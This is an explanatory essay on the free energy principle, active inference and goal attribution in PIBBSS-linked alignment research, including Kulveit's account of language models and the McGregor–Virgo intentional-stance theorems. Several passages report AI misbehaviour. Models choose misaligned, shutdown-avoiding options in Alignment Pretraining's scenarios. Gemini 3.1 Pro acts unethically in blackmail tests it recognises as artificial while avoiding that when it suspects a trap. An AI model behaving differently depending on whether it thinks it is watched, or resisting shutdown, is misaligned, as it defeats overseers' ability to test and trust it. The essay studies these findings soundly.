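# The free energy principle and active inference in PIBBSS-linked work on AI alignment

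## The free energy principle, active inference and their path into PIBBSS

The free energy principle (FEP) is the neuroscientist Karl Friston's claim that any system that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings, such as a bacterium or a brain, can be described as minimising a quantity called variational free energy. Active inference, a closely related theory of agents, holds that they reduce the expected mismatch between the world and their model of it both by changing their beliefs and by acting on the world. Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend, took up these ideas from neuroscience because their own field had not settled whether a theory of how living things perceive and act can tell us what an AI's goals are. A modern AI system gets whatever goals it has from training, not from engineers writing them into its code, and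 its behaviour so far usually fits several different guesses about what those goals are. Nobody wrote down an animal's goals either, so a theory of where those goals come from looked worth borrowing.

Much of this borrowing happened in or near PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems), which brings researchers who study natural intelligence into alignment work. In *What can we learn from biological and social systems*, the call for a first summer fellowship in 2022, the organisers aimed to apply knowledge from those fields to building human-aligned AI, an approach they call a bet. After that summer, PIBBSS explained that other disciplines already understand a good deal about intelligent and complex behaviour, and that alignment researchers can draw on this knowledge if they watch for differences between natural systems and AI designs. This condition matters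 especially for the free energy principle, because a description that fits bacteria, brains and software alike does not by itself show where they differ.

The 2022 fellowship had 20 fellows and 14 mentors and lasted three months. About five of the fellows came from philosophy, four from neuroscience and computational cognitive science, four from physics and the study of complex systems, and three from biology. The rest included a couple of economists. Nora and Dusan ran the 2023 round, which had 18 fellows and 11 mentors. Most of that year's projects concerned natural rather than social systems, because PIBBSS had gained more traction in neuroscience, dynamical systems, natural philosophy and evolutionary theory. The organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but keeps the name PIBBSS for its fellowship. For 2026, PrincInt advertised a summer fellowship in London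 and two-year postdoctoral posts at the Fields Institute in Toronto on the mathematics of interpreting neural networks. Its first winter fellowship runs in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027, and in the call for it PIBBSS reported more than 73 alumni. Neither call mentions active inference, which has been one of many interests at PIBBSS.

### Surprise and the bound on it

Active inference starts from a generative model, which describes how hidden causes produce observations and can be run forwards to simulate those observations. Suppose an animal cannot see whether there is food nearby but may smell it. The hidden cause, s, is whether food is present, and the observation, o, is whether there is a smell. The model gives each combination a probability, p(o,s), by multiplying the probability of the state before the observation, p(s), by the probability of the observation given that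 state, p(o|s). In this example, food is present with probability 0.5, and a smell occurs with probability 0.8 if food is present and 0.2 if it is absent.

The surprise of an observation is −ln p(o), the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to it. It has little to do with feeling startled. An observation that was certain has a surprise of zero, and the number climbs without limit as observations become less probable. To find p(o), though, the animal has to add up p(o,s) over every possible hidden cause. With two causes that is trivial; in anything like the real world there are far too many. The theory therefore swaps surprise for a quantity that an agent can calculate from a belief it already holds. Call that belief q(s), a probability for each possible cause. Variational free energy is then

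F = Σ q(s) ln[q(s)/p(o,s)]

where the sum runs over the causes. To see why F can never fall below the surprise, replace p(o,s) with the equivalent product p(s|o) p(o). Here p(s|o) is the exact Bayesian posterior, the belief that a perfect reasoner would hold after the observation. The formula becomes

F = Σ q(s) ln[q(s)/p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

and the last term is the surprise. The sum in front of it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it cannot be negative. The reason is that ln x is never greater than x − 1, so the same sum with its sign reversed, Σ q(s) ln[p(s|o)/q(s)], is at most Σ p(s|o) − Σ q(s), which is 1 − 1 = 0. The divergence vanishes only when q(s) is the exact posterior, and then F equals the surprise.

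Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) give the same decomposition in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* and add that the quantity is not the free energy of statistical mechanics, despite its name. In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) identify the quantity as the negative of the "evidence lower bound" that statisticians and machine-learning engineers use routinely.

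Now the animal smells something. Under its model, the probability of this was 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so the surprise is ln 2, or about 0.693. If the animal ignores the smell and keeps its old belief of (0.5, 0.5), then F = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.916. If it moves to the exact posterior, (0.8, 0.2), then F = 0.8 ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) = ln 2, equal to the surprise. Friston and colleagues also write F as complexity (how far the belief has moved from the prior) minus accuracy (how well the belief accounts for the observation). Moving to the posterior raises complexity by about 0.19 and accuracy by about 0.42.

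### How a belief can work as a goal

F now equals the surprise, so perception cannot lower F any further. The animal can lower the surprise itself only by moving to change what it observes.

With the even prior, the agent has no reason to move, because smelling and not smelling both have probability 0.5 and are equally surprising. If the prior for food is instead fixed at 0.9, the probability of a smell becomes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The surprise of smelling is then about 0.30, while not smelling has probability 0.26 and a surprise of about 1.35. An agent that acts to reduce surprise will now seek the smell. It has no reward for food, but its fixed belief that food is there makes it behave just as if it wanted food.

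The argument depends on the prior being fixed. An animal with an ordinary prior also starts at 0.9, but its belief can change. If it repeatedly sniffs a spot with no smell, and each sniff counts as independent evidence, its belief in food drops to 0.69 after one failure and 0.36 after two. The surprise of another failure drops too, from 1.35 to 0.96 to 0.54, so the animal has reduced its surprise by giving up on food. With a fixed prior, the belief does not respond to evidence, so every failure brings the full surprise of 1.35 and the animal can reduce it only by finding the smell.

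Jan Kulveit, who has mentored PIBBSS fellows and leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group, used body temperature as an example of a "fixed prior" in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. Evolution fixed the expectation of a certain temperature, so a cold animal has to get warm because it cannot revise what it expects. Kulveit dislikes the term, since "prior" normally means something a bit different, but he thinks the theory needs fixed priors because without them an active inference system would explore a little and otherwise just make its surroundings more predictable. He also doubts that evolution had to fix very much. DNA has no room for instructions about careers, but it may have room for ones about food, mating and bodily integrity, which learned beliefs can then build on. For example, someone who has learned to wear a sweater at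 ten degrees expects to have one on outdoors, and fetches it because of that expectation.

Filan questioned this, noting that philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by their "direction of fit": a belief should change to match the world, while a desire calls for the world to change to match it. Kulveit replied that action can also be inference. The brain assumes that the person will be holding a cup of tea in a few seconds and infers what their muscles are most likely to be doing now, and the arm moves accordingly. Filan objected that a picture of a cup would also put a cup in his visual field, but nobody thinks that looking at one should count as success.

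Kulveit's reply explains how one mechanism could serve both perception and action, but neither the reply nor the formula for F determines which beliefs change and which stay fixed. In the food example, the fixed prior was an extra assumption. Anyone who hopes to infer a system's goals needs to know which beliefs are fixed, and will have to learn that from the system itself.

An agent that plans must also consider observations it has not made yet. Active inference does this using expected free energy, which ranks courses of action by how well they should achieve preferred outcomes and how much information they should yield. The animal might therefore go out of its way to learn by smell which of two places holds the food, even though sniffing provides no food itself.

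### Markov blankets and the general principle

The example assumed an agent with a model. Friston's principle is more ambitious, because he wants to start from physics and derive the agent. Friston and colleagues write that many theories in biology describe what things must do to exist. They ask the reverse, "if things exist, what must they do?"

They define a "thing" using a Markov blanket, the set of variables that, once known, makes a system's inside statistically independent of its outside. They divide the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside influences the inside, and active states, through which the inside influences the outside. In their example of a single cell, the interior is the inside, the surface of the membrane is sensory, and the actin filaments beneath it, which help the cell move, are active. If you knew everything about the membrane and the filaments, you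 would learn nothing more about the water around the cell by studying the chemistry of its interior.

The modeller has some choice in where to draw the blanket. Da Costa and colleagues note that people who model human behaviour this way usually draw it around the brain, which makes a person's arm part of the environment.

In outline, the argument from the blanket assumes that the world is a set of states that drift and jitter at random but settle into a stable long-run pattern. Each sensory state then corresponds to a probability distribution over what lies outside and to a most likely internal state. Friston and colleagues define that internal state as encoding the distribution. This lets them write the typical motion of the internal and active states as a descent on free energy, so the system looks as if it is inferring what is outside and acting to confirm it. The argument depends heavily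 on this definition, which they openly call a stipulation. The "belief" therefore comes from the description, and one may reasonably ask whether the system has it in any stronger sense.

The conditions are also fairly demanding. Baltieri (2023), in *The free energy principle and the internal model principle*, lists them as they stood in early 2021. They include a unique steady state and the independence of inside and outside given the blanket, which Baltieri is careful to call an assumption and not a result. Another is that the most likely internal and external states match up, and for that one the slides refer to possible problems that Miguel Aguilera and colleagues had raised. (Neither Baltieri nor Da Costa has a known tie to PIBBSS.)

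Friston and colleagues themselves call the free energy principle almost tautological. They compare it with the principle of least action in physics, which does not explain how to throw a ball. They say that, as mathematics, it is not falsifiable. A researcher who proposes a specific generative model for a specific animal does make a falsifiable claim, and only claims of this kind can be tested against evidence.

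### Telling the theories apart

People often conflate the FEP with active inference and with predictive processing, the theory that brains work by predicting their sensory input and correcting the errors. Support for one of these does not carry over to the others. Predictive processing is the oldest. Da Costa and colleagues trace it from Helmholtz's idea of perception as unconscious inference to the predictive coding models of around 2000, and Kulveit told Filan that it is now fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists. He sees real disagreement about active inference, which dates from the mid-2000s and adds that action serves the same objective as perception. Kulveit thinks the attempt to cover all living things and ground the whole theory in physics may be too ambitious. He would still like a physics of agency to exist, and he compares the current mess to quantum mechanics in the 1920s,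 when physicists could not always tell which formulations were equivalent.

Active inference does not need the FEP. Baltieri presents it as a way of modelling agents that is set up much like reinforcement learning, the training of systems by reward, but with expected free energy as the cost function. Ideally, that function would be derived from the FEP. Active inference may also be closer to reinforcement learning than enthusiasts suppose. Da Costa and colleagues say log probabilities can be read as rewards, which in the food example would give a smell a reward of −0.30 and its absence a reward of −1.35. The LessWrong entry *free energy principle* goes further and reports a formal equivalence between active inference and "control as inference", one formulation of reinforcement learning.

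The choice of starting point changes which questions researchers ask about alignment. In Baltieri's division, someone who works from active inference assumes that there is an agent and asks, for instance, whether its goals can diverge from those its designers assigned. Someone who works from the FEP must first define agency, and so asks whether a system that is not an agent can become one over time, or whether parts that are not agents can together form one. Kulveit's comparison of language models with active inference agents takes the first approach. Nathaniel Virgo's mathematics of goals and beliefs, the subject of a talk in PIBBSS's speaker programme, is closer to the problem of defining agency.

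### How the ideas reached PIBBSS

Kulveit is the clearest route by which active inference entered PIBBSS. He had already written on active inference and language models by January 2024, when PIBBSS named him among its mentors from past years.

The fellows mostly worked on related questions rather than on the theory itself. Fellows in the 2022 cohort studied how brains shape their own rewards and approached goal-directed behaviour as a problem in dynamical systems. The following year, according to Nora and Dusan, Brady Pelkey connected causal models of incentives with dynamical ones and compared both with less formal accounts of intentional action. George Deane and Giles Howdle described systems that take the intentional stance (Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires) towards themselves, and explored the argument that such a system would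 learn to plan effectively and come to seek power.

A summer is a short time for theoretical work of this kind. In January 2024, PIBBSS began hosting full-time research affiliates, some of them former fellows. In its call for applicants, it had offered a salary for six months, with a possible extension to a year or more.

The PIBBSS speaker series began as a roughly fortnightly event for the 2022 fellows, and the organisers later opened registration to the public. Guests came from alignment, such as Alex Turner, and from well outside it, such as the biologist Michael Levin. When PIBBSS announced one February's programme, with Virgo, Konrad Körding and Daniel Polani among the speakers, it listed earlier talks by Levin, by Josh Bongard on hybrids of biology and engineering, by Aguilera on nonequilibrium neural computation and by Steve Byrnes on brain-like AI. Aguilera and Byrnes are both critics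 of the free energy principle. The January 2024 post by PIBBSS mentions an event that it co-organised with Friston, but gives no title or date and does not say that he spoke in the series.

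## Language models as incomplete active inference agents

A language model is trained to predict the next token, a word or part of one, in a large collection of text. Kulveit and Rose Hadshar (2023) argued in *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, a post from April, that such a model already acts on the world through its output, and that it falls short of being an active inference agent mainly because it gets little feedback from the effects of its actions. Most of the ideas were Kulveit's, and Hadshar did most of the writing. An academic version, *Predictive Minds* (2023), by Kulveit, Clem von Stengel and Roman Leventov, followed in November and was also a poster at a NeurIPS workshop under the title *Bridging Predictive Minds*.

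Kulveit and von Stengel, who posts as clem_acs, have both been PIBBSS mentors. Von Stengel was also a research affiliate before leading the fellowship. Neither Hadshar nor Leventov, an independent researcher and founding member of the Gaia Consortium, has a known tie to PIBBSS. A Charles University grant funded Kulveit and von Stengel's work.

### From simulators to generative models

The post starts from the "simulator" view of language models, which comes from the pseudonymous alignment writer janus. On this view, a system that has learned to continue every kind of text can imitate whatever processes produce text, including people. It might continue a physicist's lecture in one conversation and a villain's monologue in the next. The characters, which janus calls "simulacra", change, but the simulator itself is neutral among them. Kulveit told Filan that he worried because some people had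 begun to base safety arguments on this view.

Kulveit and Hadshar first translate the simulator description into the terms of predictive processing. A simulator becomes a generative model, its training loss becomes prediction error, and the next token becomes a sensory input. A token is like the smell in the food example, and the hidden cause is whatever gave rise to the text, such as an author, a topic or a state of affairs in the world. They find it hard to name any deep conceptual difference between the two descriptions.

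The translation has some content. According to predictive processing, a system with enough capacity can learn a rich model of the world just by reducing prediction error, whereas critics who call language models "stochastic parrots" say they have no such model. Kulveit and colleagues cite research that found world models inside language models. This is evidence against the parrot view, but it does little to favour active inference over its nearest rival, janus's simulator account, which also requires world models.

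Kulveit and colleagues give a more distinctive account of hallucinations, the falsehoods that models present as fact. A language model's training is like having overheard conversation as your only sense, with the speakers and the year changing every few minutes. If you heard that a woman had drawn her sword and was shouting about heretics, the source could be medieval history, a fantasy novel or someone playing a video game, and you would have to keep all three possibilities open to predict the next line well. A system that learned this way can describe invented worlds as easily as the real one. A second problem is that when the model writes, its own sentences join the user's in its context, and it continues from both without reliably telling them apart. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to a psychiatric condition in which people feel that someone else is moving their limbs. They suggest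 presenting training documents in a more orderly way and marking which text the model wrote.

### Text as action

Three differences remain between the simulator view of language models and active inference. The simulator view assumes that the system does not act. Brains learn continuously, while a language model learns before people use it. Animals also have fixed priors.

Kulveit and Hadshar address the first of these and label their confidence "borderline obvious". People publish a model's text on web pages, carry out plans it wrote, feed its output into other software and adopt its way of explaining things. Some of this later ends up in new models' training data. In the paper, Kulveit and colleagues call outputs the "action states" of the model's Markov blanket, and every token a micro-action. They are responding to a group led by Giovanni Pezzulo, who argued that living things learn their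 models through purposeful interaction with their surroundings, which grounds their understanding in a way that text cannot. Kulveit and colleagues expect most of that difference to disappear as feedback tightens.

A system's output can count as action without making the system an agent. A bus timetable affects where people stand, but nobody considers it an agent. The argument also needs the effects of the output to feed back and change the system, and on this point the post's stated confidence drops to "moderately confident". In 2023 developers trained a new base model about once a year, on old data, so little of what a model did reached its successor. The post lists several ways the feedback loop could close: continuous learning on live data, fine-tuning, internet access that serves as a sort of fast memory, and successive models similar enough that one could recognise another's traces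 as its own.

The paper counts web search, or a training environment in which actions affect reward, as only a minimal loop, because what the model does after release still does not feed into its later training. Kulveit and colleagues foresaw three ways that it could. Model output could enter the next generation's training text, developers could fine-tune on users' conversations, or a model could update continuously on its own outputs and users' replies. They ordered these from the loosest loop to the tightest. In a tighter loop, feedback returns sooner, makes up more of the training data, and reaches a system that shares more of the earlier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

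Filan asked why ordinary use does not already close the loop, since each token a model outputs joins the context it uses to generate the next. Kulveit agreed that this closes the loop while the model runs, but compared it to short-term memory that never gets stored. His guess, which he called super speculative, was that a system exposed to the loop only late or briefly would struggle to learn a deep model of cause and effect. Language models acquire most of their knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage in which they only process existing text.

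The post describes its account of what follows from a closed loop as "speculative". One of its two parts is that models should become more self-aware, since a system that affects its own input has to model where those effects come from. In the paper, Kulveit and colleagues compare this with seeing the world only through a bank of security cameras. Knowing your hair colour would help you find yourself on the screens, but waving a hand works much faster. Filan pointed out that you could also look for the desk with all the monitors. Kulveit accepted that you could find yourself without acting, but thought those methods slower and less reliable.

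The other expectation is that models will increasingly affect the world in ways that bring it closer to their beliefs. Kulveit and Hadshar say that none of this depends on intentions, and warn against reading it as a model wanting anything. The tone of the November paper is somewhat different. It has no confidence labels and calls greater self-awareness a "straightforward prediction" of active inference, but it doesn't test that prediction.

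### A toy case

As an invented example of this mutual pulling, suppose people use a certain phrase in 40% of the places where it would fit, and a model uses it in 60%. If a quarter of new text comes from the model, the phrase's share of new text is 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 60% = 45%. When developers retrain the model on that text, its rate drops to 45%. The model has raised the world's use of the phrase by five percentage points, while its own use has fallen by fifteen.

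If people keep using the phrase 40% of the time, its share falls to 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.4125 in the next round and about 0.403 in the one after, so the quirk fades. If they instead pick up the phrase from what they read and start using it 45% of the time, the share stays at 0.45 and the model has permanently changed the language.

### Does training reward influence?

The toy model influenced the world but gained nothing by doing so. From a safety perspective, a system that happens to affect the world is much less worrying than one whose training favours whatever affects it most usefully.

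janus (2023) worked through a version of this problem in *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, published three months after Kulveit and Hadshar's post. Language models are not short-sighted in their thinking, since they consider how a text will go on. Nor does training value only the next token, because it improves accuracy over the whole sequence. But training is "consequence-blind": the training text would have been the same whatever the model did. janus adds that this assumption breaks down once developers train on text that AI has written.

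It breaks down only partly. In the toy case, the retraining run compared possible models on one fixed body of text, in which the phrase had a share of 0.45. It did not compare the different bodies of text that those models would have produced. Kulveit and Hadshar's example has the same structure. A model finds a good way to explain a formula, people learn it and repeat it in papers and blogs, and the next training run reinforces the computation behind it. Because training rewards agreement with existing text, whoever wrote it, a rival company's model trained on the same papers and blogs would get the same reinforcement without having explained anything to anyone.

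A weaker claim is still defensible: computations that leave many traces in text should turn up more often in later models, even if nothing intends this. Over enough generations, the effect could start to look purposeful. This is probably the best reading of Kulveit and Hadshar, who firmly rule out intentions, but it describes slow selection rather than an agent that steers the world to make its predictions come true.

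Perdomo and colleagues (2020) introduced "performative prediction", a mathematical theory in machine learning of predictions that change what they predict. Kulveit and colleagues cite it as existing work on the effects they describe. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of an app that names the fastest route and so fills it with traffic. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) sets out the theory's distinction between performative stability and performative optimality. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that results from its own use, so that retraining on that data does not change it. It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data that would result from its own use.

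The toy case shows how ordinary retraining differs from rewarding a system for its influence. Suppose people's habit stays at 40%, each use of the phrase counts as 1 and each non-use as 0, and loss is the squared difference between that value and the model's probability. Retraining settles at 0.40, where the average loss is 0.24. If the model instead used 0.35, the phrase's share of the text would fall to 0.3875, making the text slightly easier to predict. The average loss would fall to 0.23875, even though the model's probability would no longer match the phrase's share. A system rewarded for its influence would therefore go to 0.35 and suppress the phrase, while ordinary retraining would move the same model back towards 0.40.

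When retraining converges, it reaches a stable point, which is not necessarily the optimal one. The review *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) gives a condition under which retraining reaches a single stable point, ε < γ/β, where ε is how strongly the data shift when the model changes, γ is how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β is how fast the slope of the loss can change. In the toy case ε is 0.25 and γ/β is 1, so the condition holds. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that retraining can converge even where a model's influence is very strong. If what the model predicts has some component that does not depend on the model, however small, then suitably regularised retraining converges to the direction of that component. People's steady 40% habit is such a component. This is a reason not to expect a lasting pull from retraining alone, at least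 while some part of human writing stays independent of the models. The theorem does not support this conclusion if people's habits follow the models completely.

Faster feedback alone does not change this. A model updated every minute to fit newly arrived text would still be fitting text. Reinforcement learning can reward influence directly, because it adjusts a model according to the consequences of its actions. But it reinforces influence for increasing the reward, which need not involve making anything more predictable. For example, a coding agent trained to make tests pass learns to change files because the tests then pass, even if the changes make the files no more predictable.

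Kulveit made a similar point when Filan asked about fixed priors. He agreed that a model fresh from pretraining has no real equivalent of them, and suggested that later training gives it some fixed beliefs about what a helpful assistant would say. Filan replied that people can undo a large model's safety training for under a hundred dollars, which would be odd if that training had instilled anything fundamental. Kulveit thought this was consistent with his view, because human fixed priors are there from the start and shape everything a person learns, while fine-tuning adjusts a predictor that is already trained and has a much shallower effect.

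### The 2023 predictions against later evidence

Kulveit and colleagues expected companies to close the loop for commercial reasons, and companies have done so within a single session. An agent built on a language model now runs code, reads the error message and changes the code. Some agents also keep notes that they read in later sessions, so the effects of earlier work carry over without any change to the weights. This does not confirm the prediction that agency would emerge from minimising prediction error "without intentional effort to make the models more agent-like", because developers made a great deal of such effort.

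Results on self-knowledge are mixed. *Looking Inward* tested whether GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama-3 models could predict properties of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. A model did this better than a second model trained on the first one's actual behaviour, which suggests that it had some access to itself that outsiders lack. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, using 7,000 altered versions of questions about health, business and ethics. Models' explanations of their own answers helped predict what they would do on the altered questions, more so than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. But between 5% and 15% of the self-explanations were badly misleading. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025), models generally did poorly when asked whether they would find a question hard, whether they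 would refuse it and what associations they would produce.

None of these experiments varied how tightly a model's actions fed back into it, so none tests whether feedback produces self-awareness. A model might learn about itself from articles about AI, from fine-tuning that tells it its name, or because it runs on the weights it has to predict.

Kulveit described to Filan a case that does seem to involve the slow loop through training text. If models infer what they are from text about language models, most of them should guess that they are ChatGPT, because so much of that text is about ChatGPT. He said that other companies' models do often make this mistake, though he gave no measurements. In the post's hypothetical, GPT recognizes traces of its own words and infers that it produced them. In Kulveit's case, the traces come from another company's model, but the model trained on them still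 identifies itself as that model. Feedback through public text may therefore give a model a confident but false idea of what it is.

The best controlled evidence concerns only half the loop, the path from text about AI to a model's behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, changing only the text about AI systems. They trained one version on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AIs behaving badly for one version and well for the other. They then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned but useful to an AI that sought power or wanted to avoid shutdown. Some scenarios were drawn from articles and others from textbooks, and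 the synthetic documents were written to match only those from articles.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Stories about good AIs had a large effect that carried over to scenarios with no matching documents, while stories about bad AIs had a small effect that did not. The differences partly survived further training. After all four models went through the same fine-tuning, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on stories about good AIs chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Oddly, the model trained on stories about bad AIs also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues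 suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target.

Other AI models wrote the synthetic documents, so this is a case of AI-written text changing how a later AI behaves. But the researchers decided what the documents would say and added them to the training data. The experiment supports the claim that training text shapes a model's expectations about AI, which then affect its choices, though these choices were answers on a multiple-choice test. The experiment did not test whether a model's own output would influence its successors in the same way.

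### Which self would a model learn?

By 2025 Kulveit had moved from asking whether models would form an idea of themselves to asking which idea they would form. He warned that people bring human assumptions about selfhood to their conversations with AI, such as that a mind needs one continuous identity, should dread being replaced, and is separate from others. A model that is good at predicting what the user expects will tend to behave that way. The conversation then confirms the user's assumption and may end up in training data, where later models learn it as a fact about AI. Kulveit thought that well-meaning advocates of AI rights might spread such assumptions as easily as anyone, and that models could learn to fear discontinuity even though nothing in how they are built requires it. He wanted people to be less sure of their expectations and look for concepts that suit AIs better. It is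 unclear how far this could work, since models learn nearly all their concepts from human writing.

A July 2026 post, *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, takes the 2023 argument further. It was written during an extension of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, with Richard Ngo as mentor. The post treats a model's tokens, and whatever the surrounding software does with them, as actions that close a loop with the environment. It also gives a different reason to expect self-awareness. It argues that anyone who deals with people has to model what those people expect of them, so training a model to please users pushes it to represent itself as users see it.

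The main example is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which researchers at Google DeepMind found often recognised a test as artificial and behaved unethically anyway. It was more inclined to do so when it took the test for a puzzle or a simulation, and it avoided the unethical option when it suspected a trap. According to the post, a system with stable preferences about blackmail should not vary like this, but one that continues whichever scenario seems most coherent would. This explanation is reasonable, but reinforcement learning could have produced the same pattern by rewarding Gemini for doing whatever a task appeared to call for. The post's slogan that there is no reward function, "just prediction all the way down", is also hard to reconcile with its reliance on post-training, much of which uses rewards.

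Its definitions are more useful than the slogan. An action is, roughly, a belief that becomes more likely to be true because the system holds it. For example, if I believe that I will pick up the glass, I pick it up. A goal is something the system expects to happen and expects to depend on its actions. "I will be hydrated" is a goal, but "the sun will rise" is not, because the sun will rise whatever I do. The author admits that this definition leaves out long-term goals, since hardly any Olympic champions grew up expecting a medal. To include them, the author proposes a "drive", a bias towards one belief strong enough that other beliefs, such as those about diet and training, change to fit it. A drive is very close to the fixed prior of active inference, but the author does not yet have the mathematics to explain where drives come from or which one prevails when two conflict.

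## When a system can be said to have goals and beliefs

A thermostat turns the heating on when a room gets cold. An engineer can explain this by describing the switch inside it, though most people would understand just as well if told that the thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees and believes it is colder than that. Explaining behavior by goals and beliefs is optional for a thermostat, but it may be the only usable approach for a robot or a language model whose workings nobody understands well, so it matters what would make such an explanation correct.

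McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) address this question mathematically in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They follow Dennett in treating "agent" as a description that an observer chooses to apply, and ask which such descriptions are consistent with what a system does. They leave open whether a thermostat lacks something that a true agent has, and do not claim to give a full account of Dennett's ideas. The proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). PIBBSS supported both papers financially and technically. McGregor also had a scholarship from Kulveit's research group, and a Templeton Foundation grant supported Virgo.

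### Attributing a world and a goal

A theorist might study a robot that someone else built for an unknown purpose. At each time step, the robot receives one of a finite number of sensor values and takes one of a finite number of actions, possibly at random. The theorist knows the robot's policy, meaning how likely it is to take each action after any possible history. McGregor and colleagues represent this policy as a "transducer", which gives a probability for each output. After producing an output and receiving an input, it turns into another transducer that describes how the robot will behave from then on. The definition doesn't refer to the robot's wiring or memory.

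This assumes far more knowledge than anyone has about a real AI system, which researchers can test on only a tiny share of its possible inputs. Assuming so much makes the negative results stronger, because more testing can't settle a question that would remain open even with complete knowledge of the system's behaviour.

The theorist now invents a world for the robot. It takes the robot's actions as inputs and returns sensor values, along with a signal that marks whether the robot has succeeded at that step. The robot cannot see this signal. McGregor and colleagues call the combination of world and signal a "teleo-environment". The attributed goal is to succeed at least once, and further successes don't matter. If no other policy would have a better chance of achieving this goal in the invented world, the theorist may describe the robot as believing that it lives in that world and trying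 to succeed there. This test does not involve the real world, so a robot can count as perfectly rational even if the world it is said to believe in does not exist.

Suppose a prize is in box A or box B, with probability 0.5 each. The robot gets two tries, each opening one box, and its sensors show the same thing whether or not it finds the prize. Opening A and then B always finds the prize, while opening A twice finds it only half the time. A robot that opens A and then B is therefore optimal, and the theorist may say that it wants the prize and initially believes that each box is equally likely to hold it.

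The theorist could also say that the robot does not want prizes and believes it must open A and then B to stop an alarm. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a system's rewards from its behaviour, usually avoid some of this ambiguity by assuming they know the environment. McGregor and colleagues instead let the goal and the believed environment vary together.

### Why behaviour does not pick out the agents

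Every system fits some description of this kind. McGregor and colleagues describe a "doom" environment, in which success never occurs. Every policy there has zero chance of success, so every policy is optimal. A theorist could therefore attribute an impossible goal to a brick, but this description is trivial because it doesn't help predict what the brick will do.

A stricter criterion would require a world in which the robot's policy is the only optimal one, so that its behaviour could be worked out from the attributed beliefs and goal. McGregor and colleagues proved that such a world exists if and only if the policy is deterministic, meaning that it never chooses at random. A random policy fails because it is a mixture of other policies, and its chance of success is the average of theirs. At least one of those policies must do as well as the average, so the random policy cannot be the only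 optimal one.

To show that every deterministic policy passes, they constructed a world tailored to the policy. Success occurs with probability 3/4 at each step as long as the robot does exactly what the policy prescribes, and a single departure sends it to the doom environment permanently. A robot that follows the policy has a (1/4)ⁿ chance of not having succeeded after n steps, which shrinks towards zero, so it eventually succeeds with probability 1. A robot that departs at the first step gets only one try and succeeds with probability 3/4. The chance at each step has to stay below 1, because a robot that was sure it had already succeeded could do anything afterwards without loss.

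McGregor and colleagues describe this as "in a sense" a no-go theorem. The systems that a goal can specify have nothing in common except that they are deterministic, so they share no other distinctive behaviour that a test for agents could detect. Determinism has little to do with having a purpose. Language models, for example, normally pick each token at random from a set of probabilities, so no attributed goal uniquely specifies their behaviour. If a user changes one setting so that the model always takes the most probable token, some attributed goal does, but nobody would think the change had given the model a purpose.

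The theorem does not rule out every behavioural test. In 2018 Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed a Bayesian method for telling agents from mere devices, and McGregor and colleagues think their own result challenges this method. Such a method can still work if the researcher decides beforehand which goals are plausible, but then the verdict depends partly on that decision.

### Updating as if success had not yet come

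If a robot has beliefs, they should change sensibly as it learns. In the box example, the robot has opened A and received no information from its sensors. Ordinary Bayesian updating leaves each box with probability 0.5, so opening A again looks as good as opening B. Yet the optimal robot opens B. To explain this, the theorist has to update the robot's beliefs as though it also knew that it had not yet succeeded. The prize then cannot be in A, so B gets probability 1.

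McGregor and colleagues call this "value-laden filtering", because the update depends on the goal as well as on the evidence. It follows from the way in which chances of success add up:

P(success at least once) = P(success now) + P(no success now) × P(success later, given none now)

The robot's later actions affect only the last factor, which is calculated assuming that success has not yet occurred. If a different continuation would make that factor larger, the robot could have planned to switch to it, so its original policy would not have been optimal. Therefore, if a description fits an optimal robot at one step, the description updated in this way fits it at the next.

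In an example of their own, an agent has a 0.9 chance of succeeding at the first step. If it succeeds, it enters a world where one action would bring success again. If it fails, it enters a world where only a different action works. Its sensors cannot tell the two worlds apart. The agent should always take the action suited to the rarer world, because in the common one it has already succeeded. An observer who assumed that the agent updated its beliefs in the ordinary way would conclude that it was badly mistaken about which world it was in.

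The theorist can also keep ordinary updating by changing the attributed goal. In the box example, the new goal counts only the first time the robot finds the prize. After opening A, the robot still gives each box probability 0.5, but opening A again can no longer succeed, while opening B succeeds half the time. McGregor and colleagues proved that such an adjustment is always possible for an optimal policy. The theorist can therefore describe the same robot either as certain that the prize is in B, or as unsure where it is and interested only in a first success, and no observation of the robot's behaviour could distinguish the two descriptions.

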